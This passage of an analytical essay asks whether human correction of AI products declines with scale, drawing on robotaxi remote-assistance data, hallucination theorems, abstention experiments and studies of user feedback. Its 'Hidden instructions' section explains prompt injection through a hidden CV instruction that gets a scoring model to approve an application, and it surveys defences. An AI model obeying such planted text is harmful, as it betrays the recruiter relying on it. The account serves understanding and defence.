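The exponent depends on how common the rare kinds are. Suppose the probability of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^(−k), with k greater than 1. After n requests, the product has typically met the kinds whose probability is above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/k). The kinds it hasn't met have a combined probability proportional to n^(−(1−1/k)). So if the product handles every kind correctly once it has seen an example, and none before, then

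β = 1 − 1/k.

With k = 2 this gives 0.5, and with k = 1.5 it gives 0.33. It never reaches 1, so a growing product that learned only by memorising would meet more unfamiliar requests every day. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed the simplest model he could construct that produces power-law learning curves, partly to find out whether such curves are universal or depend on the data's distribution.

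A good model does more than memorise, so it can handle many requests unlike any it has seen. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide requests into kinds, and it assumes that the mix of requests stays the same. If a company enters a new country or releases a feature, the mix changes, and counts from its old customers will understate how many requests are new.

### What happens to one correction

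A correction improves a product only if several later steps go well. Suppose a customer contacts a shop's support assistant to return a sale coat that arrived with a torn sleeve. The model drafts a refusal because sale items are final, and a reviewer replaces it with a refund offer.

Review software stores the AI's answer and the reviewer's corrected version, but not the reason for the change unless it is designed to ask. A reviewer who changes an answer to offer a refund on a sale coat may have done so because the coat was faulty, the customer was a regular, or the shop had changed its policy that morning. A model trained on the two answers could learn any of these reasons, or that all sale items are returnable. Typing a reason might take the reviewer 15 seconds, which would add about 8% to a three-minute check.

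Makers of driverless vehicles keep fuller records than most. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucking company Aurora records each remote assistance session from the moment a specialist opens the tool, and reviews sessions to improve the product. In the same set of letters to Senator Markey, May Mobility says it saves every proposal from its agents in the vehicle's log and records the agents' screens during their shifts, but does not keep the raw data streamed to them after a session ends.

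One reviewer may overturn a model's refusal to accept a torn coat for return, while another approves the same refusal in a similar case. The model can't satisfy both reviewers, and more examples of the same disagreement won't help. The correction rate then stops falling. Managers need a clear returns policy at this point, but they may conclude that they have reached the limits of the technology.

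Reviewers can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A company that used that session as an example of good driving would teach its cars to do the same. Motional writes in its letter that path plans reviewed by its agents can become "high-confidence training data". This is reasonable only if the agents are rarely wrong. The doctors who edited faulty drafts but left the errors in show that a reviewer's approval can be a poor label.

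If the correction gets through these steps, an engineer has to choose how to apply it. Changing the model's written instructions takes effect within hours, but the change applies to every request, including ones the engineer hasn't thought of. Retraining is slower and needs many examples, but the model may then also handle related cases correctly, such as chipped cups and broken zips.

Either remedy can cause new errors. An instruction to refund sale items that arrive damaged might lead the model to refund items that customers damaged themselves. If the change corrects 0.2% of answers but makes another 0.1% wrong, the shop gets only half the benefit, yet everyone thinks the fix worked because the torn-coat corrections stop. Casado and Bornstein note that one upgrade routinely affects dozens of applications. The shop can check for new errors by rerunning a large set of old requests, including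 the one about the coat, before each release. Waymo (2025) describes a similar cycle, in which driving data leads to improvements that the company tests on the road and in simulation before release.

Losing ordinary corrections does less than proportional harm. If a company can use only a random quarter of its corrections, its closable correction rate is 4^β times as high as it would be with all of them, or about 1.5 times as high at a β of 0.3. Most corrections repeat something the product has had many chances to learn. The rare ones are much more useful, and Casado and Bornstein advise companies to build a process for finding unusual inputs, collecting similar examples and retraining on them. They write that Tesla assembled a huge collection of odd stop signs for this purpose.

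### Remote helpers for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis offer the best public evidence on whether the need for people falls, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. General Motors' Cruise had one for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

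Cruise released its figures after The New York Times reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The company said a car started a remote help session every four to five miles and that sessions took up 2–4% of driving time. Many were quick confirmations. Others ended before a worker looked, because the cars requested help before it was clear that they needed it.

The two ratios aren't directly comparable because Waymo's covers its whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, while Cruise's seems to count only cars in operation. If 35% to 47% of Waymo's cars were on the road at a typical moment, the two companies would have had the same ratio.

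Miles driven make a fairer comparison. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week with 11,760 hours of agent time, or at least 340 miles per agent-hour. If Cruise's cars averaged 10 miles an hour in city traffic, they covered 150 to 200 miles per agent-hour, and Waymo would need about half as much help per mile. If Cruise's cars averaged 20 miles an hour, there would be no clear difference.

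Even a real difference in staffing wouldn't prove that Waymo's cars request help less often. Multiplying Cruise's figures suggests that its agents spent between 30% and 80% of their time in sessions, so a company could cover more cars per agent by keeping its staff busier, as large teams can. Outsiders would need the number of requests per mile to settle this, and all seven companies refused to give Senator Markey that number. In its letter, Waymo said only that the number has "materially" fallen and that the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers.

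Waymo can probably find enough agents for ordinary days, whether or not more data reduces how often each car requests help. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a Semafor report that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October and wants five times as many within 14 months. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If all the requests came from closable gaps with a β of 0.3, and data grew in step with the fleet, about 260 would be enough. Neither is a large number for a taxi company of that size, though a day like the San Francisco outage would need many more.

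Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, gave a reason why a company might not close a gap even if it could. He said that cars already needed help so little, during 2–4% of driving time, that reducing it much further would not save much, and that having people review some situations was useful. At $30 an hour, one agent for every 15 to 20 cars costs $1.50 to $2 per car for each hour of driving. Halving that would save very little in a small fleet but much more in a fleet of 20,000, so a company has more reason to resume the engineering work as it grows.

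A larger fleet also encounters rare events more often. An event that occurs once in ten million miles happens about every two years to a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week, and every two and a half weeks to one that drives four million. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over their handling of construction zones, and it quotes an expert who expects companies to find more such cases as they expand. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how cars in a growing number of cities keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle. Waymo's claim about requests per mile could still be true, because the total number of requests can rise while the rate falls.

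### Test drivers who kept taking over

The closest thing to a case in which corrections did not reduce the need for people is in an older set of records from driverless cars. California requires companies to report disengagements, which occur when a car under test leaves autonomous mode and the driver takes over. Sometimes the car detects a problem and hands over control, and sometimes the driver decides to step in even though the car has detected nothing wrong.

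*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a survey of these reports up to 2019. As the companies gained experience, their cars handed over control less often, but drivers kept taking over at a high rate. The paper attributes the drivers' takeovers to a lack of trust in the technology. If that is right, the cars may have improved a good deal without drivers changing their behavior.

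A less reassuring explanation is that the cars had improved only at handling the problems they could detect. A driver who steps in when the car has detected no problem may be preventing the kind of error that a product never refers to a reviewer. The reports contain too little detail to tell these explanations apart. A company that counts only its product's own requests for help could see steady progress in either case.

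*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest disengagement rate of any manufacturer fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. The rate fell by 27% a year, enough to offset 37% annual growth in miles driven. But the paper also notes that the rate can fall because drivers come to trust a car that hasn't changed. The number of times people step in is therefore a poor measure of how often they need to, and can be either too high or too low.

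*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites an analysis by Banerjee and colleagues in which disengagements per mile fell over three years as miles accumulated, but remained above the manufacturers' targets after millions of miles. It warns against extrapolating such trends. The rate may be falling slowly, approaching a high floor, or both, and three years of data can't show which.

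### Gains that come from better models

The largest recent improvements have come from new general models, not from any one product's corrections. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

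The share of projects that fell short dropped from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months, a 40% decrease. If a product's errors fell at that pace, review work per use would shrink fast enough to offset growth in use of about 60% a year, even if the company learned nothing from its own corrections. The index covers many kinds of freelance work, so errors in a particular product may fall faster or slower.

Better models can also create review work. Suppose a project takes a professional 10 hours, checking an agent's version takes 1 hour, and a professional has to redo any failed version from scratch. If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, using it takes 10.75 hours of human time on average, so a sensible client wouldn't use it and would have nothing to review. At a 41.3% success rate, the average falls to 6.87 hours, and the client should use the agent and check every result. The break-even success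 rate is 10%, where the average time saved equals the hour spent checking.

At a success rate of 90%, the average would be 2 hours per project, half of it spent checking. Raising the rate further would save the client at most one hour per project, because someone would still have to open every result to find the few that failed. To save the checking time as well, the client would need a reliable way to identify the good results before anyone opens them.

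## Gaps that lie in the models

Some researchers argue that language models will always make certain errors, however much data or engineering a company adds. If they are right, part of the correction work in any product built on these models will grow in proportion to use. That conclusion may not hold if the argument is only about a model working alone, because a whole product can also look things up, run other software or decline to answer.

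### Facts that appear only once in training

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Errors in the training data cause some hallucinations, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that certain models would produce them even if all their training data were true.

The theorem concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. It covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules. The theorem also assumes the model is roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things actually happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

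Suppose 20% of the birthdays that people mention in writing are missing from a model's training data. If the model is calibrated, at least about 20% of the birthdays it mentions will be ones it never saw. It can't tell which unseen dates are right, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but the Good–Turing estimate approximates their share.

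In symbols, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, MF is the Good–Turing estimate (the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n), F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. The bound's last two terms are tiny when there are many documents and far more plausible false statements than true ones. Kalai and Vempala also assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without the second assumption, the bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

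Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They start from the idea that a model can't avoid producing false statements if it can't recognise them. To test recognition, they use a set of statements of which half are true and half are random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| the number of valid statements, and δ the miscalibration at that threshold. The share of the model's own output that is false is then

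err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with the model's output. A false statement that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes. Wrongly rejecting true statements also leads to errors, because a calibrated model assigns about as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. There are too few true statements to account for all of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

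For arbitrary facts this gives a bound in terms of the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

|E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, a base model trained on a billion examples will be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples, the guarantee is only 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to sr, so for large training sets the bound can't be much higher.

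It is reasonable to assume that base models are calibrated, because their training rewards calibration. If a model gave too much probability to a whole group of statements, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions.

The theorem does not explain every hallucination. Most publications appear in several places, such as an author's website and other papers' reference lists, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references like the ones that got past conference reviewers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. They also see no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, since it could check its statements against the source. A company whose product summarises documents therefore can't cite the theorem as proof that the product's errors are inherent.

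### Guessing or declining to answer

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the simple counterexample of a program that answers what it can with a database and a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know". It never hallucinates. It isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, but users don't need an assistant that reproduces the statistics of written text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, likewise says that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when uncertain, although their accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

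The bound therefore limits models that guess. They keep guessing after further training partly because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and declining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The paper attributes hallucination to incentives, not to an inherent deficiency of language models. OpenAI employs two of its four authors and has an interest in that conclusion, but the measured rates mostly support it.

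In November 2025, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong on its hard factual recall questions. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it answers about 12% incorrectly. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the company has since removed questions that became too easy.

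When Fable 5.2 fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one about 57% of the time (12 out of 21) and otherwise declines or answers in part. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, the figure is 4%. The next lowest is 8%, for the much smaller LFM3-1.7B, so a model can decline well without much knowledge. *Jais 3* (2026) reports a similar split. When its six Arabic and English models can't answer a factual question correctly, they usually respond that they can't, while two of the three frontier models it compares them with nearly always guess. How often a model guesses evidently depends on how its developer trained it.

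When a model declines to answer, it avoids making a false statement but leaves the user without an answer, and in many products the question then goes to a person. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper shows how large this effect can be. They asked four leading models of late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions, then tried a simple check in which each model answered twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions, calculated from the paper's scores.

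| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

With the check, a company using Gemini 3 Pro for 10,000 such questions would send out 900 wrong answers instead of 2,800, but it would leave 3,000 questions unanswered instead of 100. The model would have answered about 1,000 of those 3,000 correctly without the check. Most products get easier questions, so their numbers would be lower, but the same trade-off applies.

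Looking up a fact is better than declining to answer, because it supplies the missing information. If the product can search a register of births, it doesn't matter how often a birthday appeared in the training data. But Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing.

### Errors made with confidence

A model can decline the right questions only if something distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. In the experiment above, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, presumably because the model made the same mistake twice. Two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers passed. It had already declined a third of the questions without the check, so its remaining errors were probably answers it was more confident in.

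All four models were also overconfident. When the instructions gave 75% credit for declining a question, each model would have scored better by declining every question, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were right.

A product that refers only uncertain cases to people will miss errors like these. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six models to decline to answer when their confidence was low. They still answered 39% of all questions wrongly. In more than nine in ten of these errors (36% of all questions), the model's confidence had been too high for the method to detect the error. The models did worst on obscure subjects. Llama-8B, a small model, hallucinated on 89% of questions about the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% of those about the most popular quarter. Larger models answer more questions about obscure subjects correctly,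 so these percentages are a poor guide to the error rates of current products.

A model's confidence also may not drop when information is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models clinical multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was unavailable and "insufficient information" was an option. Of the models tested, GPT-4o chose that option most often, but only 38.2% of the time. GPT-5 picked a wrong answer 80.8% of the time. Both models are now old, and exam-style questions may encourage guessing, but the result is worrying for a hospital that relies on its software to flag incomplete records.

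Sometimes a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that do not exist. On average, they wrongly confirmed that the concept existed 16.2% of the time, but when asked what it meant, they made up a meaning 33.4% of the time. A product could reduce such errors by having the model first judge whether the concept exists. This would also leave some questions about real concepts unanswered, since the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

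Misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data are harder to catch. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently, so agreement among its own answers is weaker evidence than agreement with a good outside source. If every text the model learned from gave the same wrong date, nothing inside the model would mark that date as doubtful, but a product could catch the error by consulting a better record.

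Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. If it gives a million answers a day at exactly 99% confidence, about 10,000 of them are wrong, and no confidence threshold can separate these from the rest. To find them, the company needs information that the confidence score doesn't contain.

### Questions built to defeat every model

A second argument comes from the theory of computation. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computer program that always produces some output, and the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to each question. They count the model as hallucinating if its answer differs from f's on even one question. They prove that for every such model there is an f for which it hallucinates.

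The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century. It lists all the models and all the questions in order, along with every model's answer to every question. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Here the correct answer is always one more than the number in bold.

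| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. Retraining doesn't help, because the list includes every version of every model after any amount of training. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

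The proof is sound, but a company can learn very little from it about its product. The function f is built only to contradict the models and has no connection to questions that people ask. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the practical example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot produce. A person given the same request would also fail. The construction works against any computer program, and against a human reviewer if a program could in principle reproduce that person's answers.

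A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail rarely. If it failed only on questions longer than a million characters, hardly any user would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, provided something is known about how long the inputs tend to be. Both theorems can be true, and because the error rate can be made this low, the errors that Xu and colleagues proved inevitable don't make a gap inherent.

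Suzuki and colleagues' result is no more useful for planning. It holds because there are only finitely many inputs below any given length, so a model could in principle learn them all. But there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, counting only letters and spaces. Neither theorem gives an error rate for any real product.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless takes the infinite set of failures as proof that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Xu and colleagues conclude that models should not make safety-critical decisions without aids such as knowledge bases or human control. That may be good advice, but their theorem can't support it without an estimate of how often the errors occur. They also accept that the theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge about the correct answers, and that a model can avoid hallucinating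 by never answering.

A more practical part of their paper covers problems that take too long to compute. For example, a model with limited computing time can't list every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet once n is large, because the list doubles with each extra character. Other problems are hard only if certain unproven assumptions in computer science hold. More tools won't remove this kind of limit, since the tools are computer programs too, but the product can recognise many such requests and decline them.

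### Hidden instructions

The third argument concerns security. Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. If the model follows that instruction, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that makes a model follow commands in text it should only read.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that this problem may never be fully solved. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a website field, such as the one for a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives the instructions and the CV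 as one sequence of text, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next.

Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training models to prioritise genuine instructions, marking untrusted text as data, or trying to detect attacks. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data made attacks harder, but advises customers to distrust any product that is claimed to stop them completely. Blocking known phrases works badly because attackers can endlessly reword a command.

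David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, an approach that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich have developed. For example, if a model reads an email from a stranger, the system should give it no more privileges than the stranger has. This can prevent the worst outcomes, such as hidden text in a CV making the system send out confidential files. It doesn't stop the hidden text from raising the candidate's score, because the product only works if the CV can influence the score.

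An attacker can also try again, so a low average failure rate protects less against attacks than against ordinary errors. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 99.3%. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% still leaves a 39% chance. Confidence scores may not help, since a model can mistake the hidden text for a genuine instruction and follow it with high confidence. A reviewer who sees only the CV's final score can't detect the attack, and even one who opens the CV may miss the hidden text.

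In practice, the case for calling this gap inherent is stronger than the case for calling hallucination inherent, because a model can't avoid the gap by declining to answer. But this is an expert's unproven judgement about current models, and developers might one day build models that process instructions and data separately.

### Limits that later models removed

Earlier models had limits that seemed just as firmly built in. The dominant language models of the 1980s were trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model has to predict "her" or "his" from "out of" alone. If both sentences are equally common, its prediction will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it was trained on. Using more of the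 preceding words would have required exponentially more data. Newer kinds of model can use the whole sentence, so the limit no longer applies.

Counting letters was a more recent example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Other models gave answers as high as 7. Models process text in chunks called tokens and split this word into something like D/EEP/SEE/K, so they have no direct access to its letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, still uses tokens but spells the word out and counts correctly.

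The gap for trigram models was inherent to that kind of model, but companies could switch to another kind. The letter-counting gap closed even though its apparent cause remained. So models processing instructions and data together doesn't prove that they will always confuse the two often enough to matter. But nobody was trying to make the models miscount, and a method that works on ordinary inputs may still fail against someone searching for an input that defeats it.

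### What a product can add to the model

Whether a gap is inherent often depends on what else the product contains.

| Cause of the error | Model used alone | Product with search, other software and the option to decline |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary fact that was rare in training | It can only guess or decline | The gap is closable if the fact is in a record the product can reach |
| A misconception learned in training | It may have no sign that anything is wrong | The gap is closable if a better source exists and the product checks it |
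| Hidden instructions | Current models have no reliable defence | Limits on actions reduce the harm, but the text can still distort judgements |
| A fact nobody recorded, or a problem too long to compute | No model can answer reliably | No product can answer reliably, but it can decline |

The last row applies to any predictor that lacks the information or time it needs, which usually includes the reviewer. If no record of someone's birthday exists, sending the question to a person adds cost without producing an answer. A reviewer helps only by obtaining something the product can't, as M's trainers did when they phoned a restaurant. If the product learns to make the call itself, that need for a person disappears.

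## Gaps that lie in users, and how to tell the kinds apart

Even a model that never invented a fact or misread a document would need correcting, because users leave out things it needs to know, change their minds when they see a result, and disagree with one another about what a good result is. They also overlook errors, so the company has fewer corrections to learn from, and they bring harder work as a product improves.

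### Requests that leave out what matters

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to plan seven days in China in July but doesn't mention which passport they hold or that they have already seen Beijing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this kind of request underspecified, because it omits essential requirements and "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. Users are therefore unlikely to stop making such requests.

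Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three products: a travel adviser, a tool that explains code and a writer of product descriptions. They gave three models instructions that stated only some of the requirements, then checked the output against all of them. Leaving a requirement out reduced accuracy on it by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement almost every time. They did best on formatting requirements (70.7%) and much worse on those that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

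Developers can close much of this gap, because the missing instructions were theirs to write. A developer who notices that the assistant forgets weather warnings can add a line that fixes the problem for every later user. This works less well as the list of instructions grows. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when the instructions contained 19 requirements. Newer models probably handle long lists better. Yang and colleagues also got better results by choosing which requirements to state and leaving out those the model met by default. But a default can change when the vendor updates the model, and large drops in accuracy were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

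No developer, however, can write down in advance what the traveller leaves out. More data can teach a model what most visitors to China want to see, but not whether this traveller has already been to Beijing.

A clarifying question solves the problem if the product notices that something is missing and the user is there to answer and knows the answer. The price is the user's time. Let w be the chance that the product's best guess is wrong, k the time the user would lose through a wrong guess, and q the time needed to answer. Asking saves time on average when

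w × k > q.

If sorting out a meeting with the wrong David takes a user five minutes and answering a question takes 15 seconds, a scheduling assistant should ask which David the user means whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An agent whose wrong guess would waste half an hour of the user's time should ask when the chance is above 0.8%. But a long task can contain a hundred such choices, and answering a question about each would take the user 25 minutes.

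These answers still take human time, but users supply it, so the available time grows with the number of users. The vendor's reviewers could rarely give these answers, because they don't know which David the user meant either.

Coding agents seem to rarely ask for clarification. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on its work in about 50%. Anthropic found in its own data that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but this comparison left out the objections users make after the agent has finished, which account for most of the 50% in *SWE-chat*.

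That 50% is also a poor measure of how often the agent was wrong, because Baumann and colleagues count a message as a correction if the user supplies missing information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users from recorded sessions, does not count it as pushback when a person adds "information the agent could not have had". A company that wants to know whether it will need fewer people over time should count corrections of the agent's mistakes separately from messages that supply such information.

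Even the reasons people give for intervening need careful sorting. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) distinguishes interventions that correct an agent's mistakes from those that restore the user's preferences, which instructions often leave out. But one of its examples of a neglected preference is an agent that ignored a request for shoes "under $100". The user had stated that limit, so a better agent would have followed it without help.

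### Standards that form on seeing the output

Sometimes the user can't answer a clarifying question because they don't yet know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners set up automatic checks for a product that picked well-known people and organisations out of tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading the outputs. The researchers call this criteria drift.

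Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two of the five first rejected any answer containing something other than a proper noun, but later decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

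A product that learned from the early grades would have picked up a standard its users had already dropped. The study was small. Each person also had at most 40 minutes, so their criteria might have settled with more practice.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested a longer interval by having 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other ideas written by AI. The two ratings agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI system to choose ideas that matched the first ratings. Its new choices appeared better, but the gain disappeared once the team adjusted for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed.

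Zhang and colleagues call this drift, though much of it may be inconsistency. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and people weighted each criterion about the same as before. The distinction between drift and inconsistency matters to a company that trains on corrections, because averaging many ratings removes random inconsistency, but if people's standards have changed, adding more old ratings only makes the product better at meeting the old standard.

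Looking over a plan early takes users much less time than reviewing the finished work. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the step in which the agent finishes its plan and asks to begin made up 0.1% of all its actions, but was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Users apparently read the plan and realised that they wanted something else. Each person has to work out what they want for each new project, so the need for this check doesn't fade as the product learns from past use.

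### People who disagree about the right answer

In Shankar and colleagues' study, two participants wanted different rules about hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the product to leave Nike out, and the other wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. The same automatic check suited the second participant but not the first. No single answer could have satisfied both, even though nothing was wrong with the model.

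Developers of machine learning systems usually treat differences in how people label the same item as noise and try to remove them from their training data. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a single right answer exists. People may disagree because the task is subjective or because several answers are plausible. Plank argues that these differences affect every stage of building a system, including the tests used to measure whether it has improved.

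In content moderation, disagreement among moderators can produce corrections that never end. Suppose 70% of a social network's moderators would remove a certain post as abusive, and 30% would leave it up. If a model sides with the majority and removes the post, a randomly chosen moderator will still overturn the decision 30% of the time. Two randomly chosen moderators would disagree even more often, 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the model agrees with the moderators more often than they agree with each other.

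If one post in ten is this contentious and everyone agrees on the rest, reviewers will overturn 3% of a perfect model's decisions, or 3,000 for every 100,000 posts they check. These corrections can't make the model right more often, but they can teach it which posts people disagree about, and that helps in deciding which ones to refer.

The network can reduce disagreement among its staff by adopting a rule, for example that moderators must remove any insult aimed at a named person, even a joke. Experts applying that rule would agree much more often, but they would also remove some friendly teasing. Deciding on the rule takes authority more than expertise, and the network has to do it only once. But users whose jokes are removed will still think the decision was wrong, and if they can appeal to a person, the number of appeals will grow with the number of posts.

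### Errors that nobody reports

A company can learn from an error only if someone notices it and says so. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The models found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some users had accepted a confident wrong answer, others had received a plausible answer to a slightly different question, and many left the conversation.

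The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. Most contained a single message from the user, who may well have noticed the problem and given up. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign from the user fell to about 50%. Potts and Sudhof also used four newer models to generate new answers to 2,000 of the old requests, and report that failures became much rarer but mostly stayed invisible. That they stayed invisible means little, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them.

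Buttons for rating answers collect even less. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The people who click are also self-selected, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out about ratings of Claude, and may mostly rate answers that were unusually good or bad. The company can't learn from a thumbs down what the right answer would have been.

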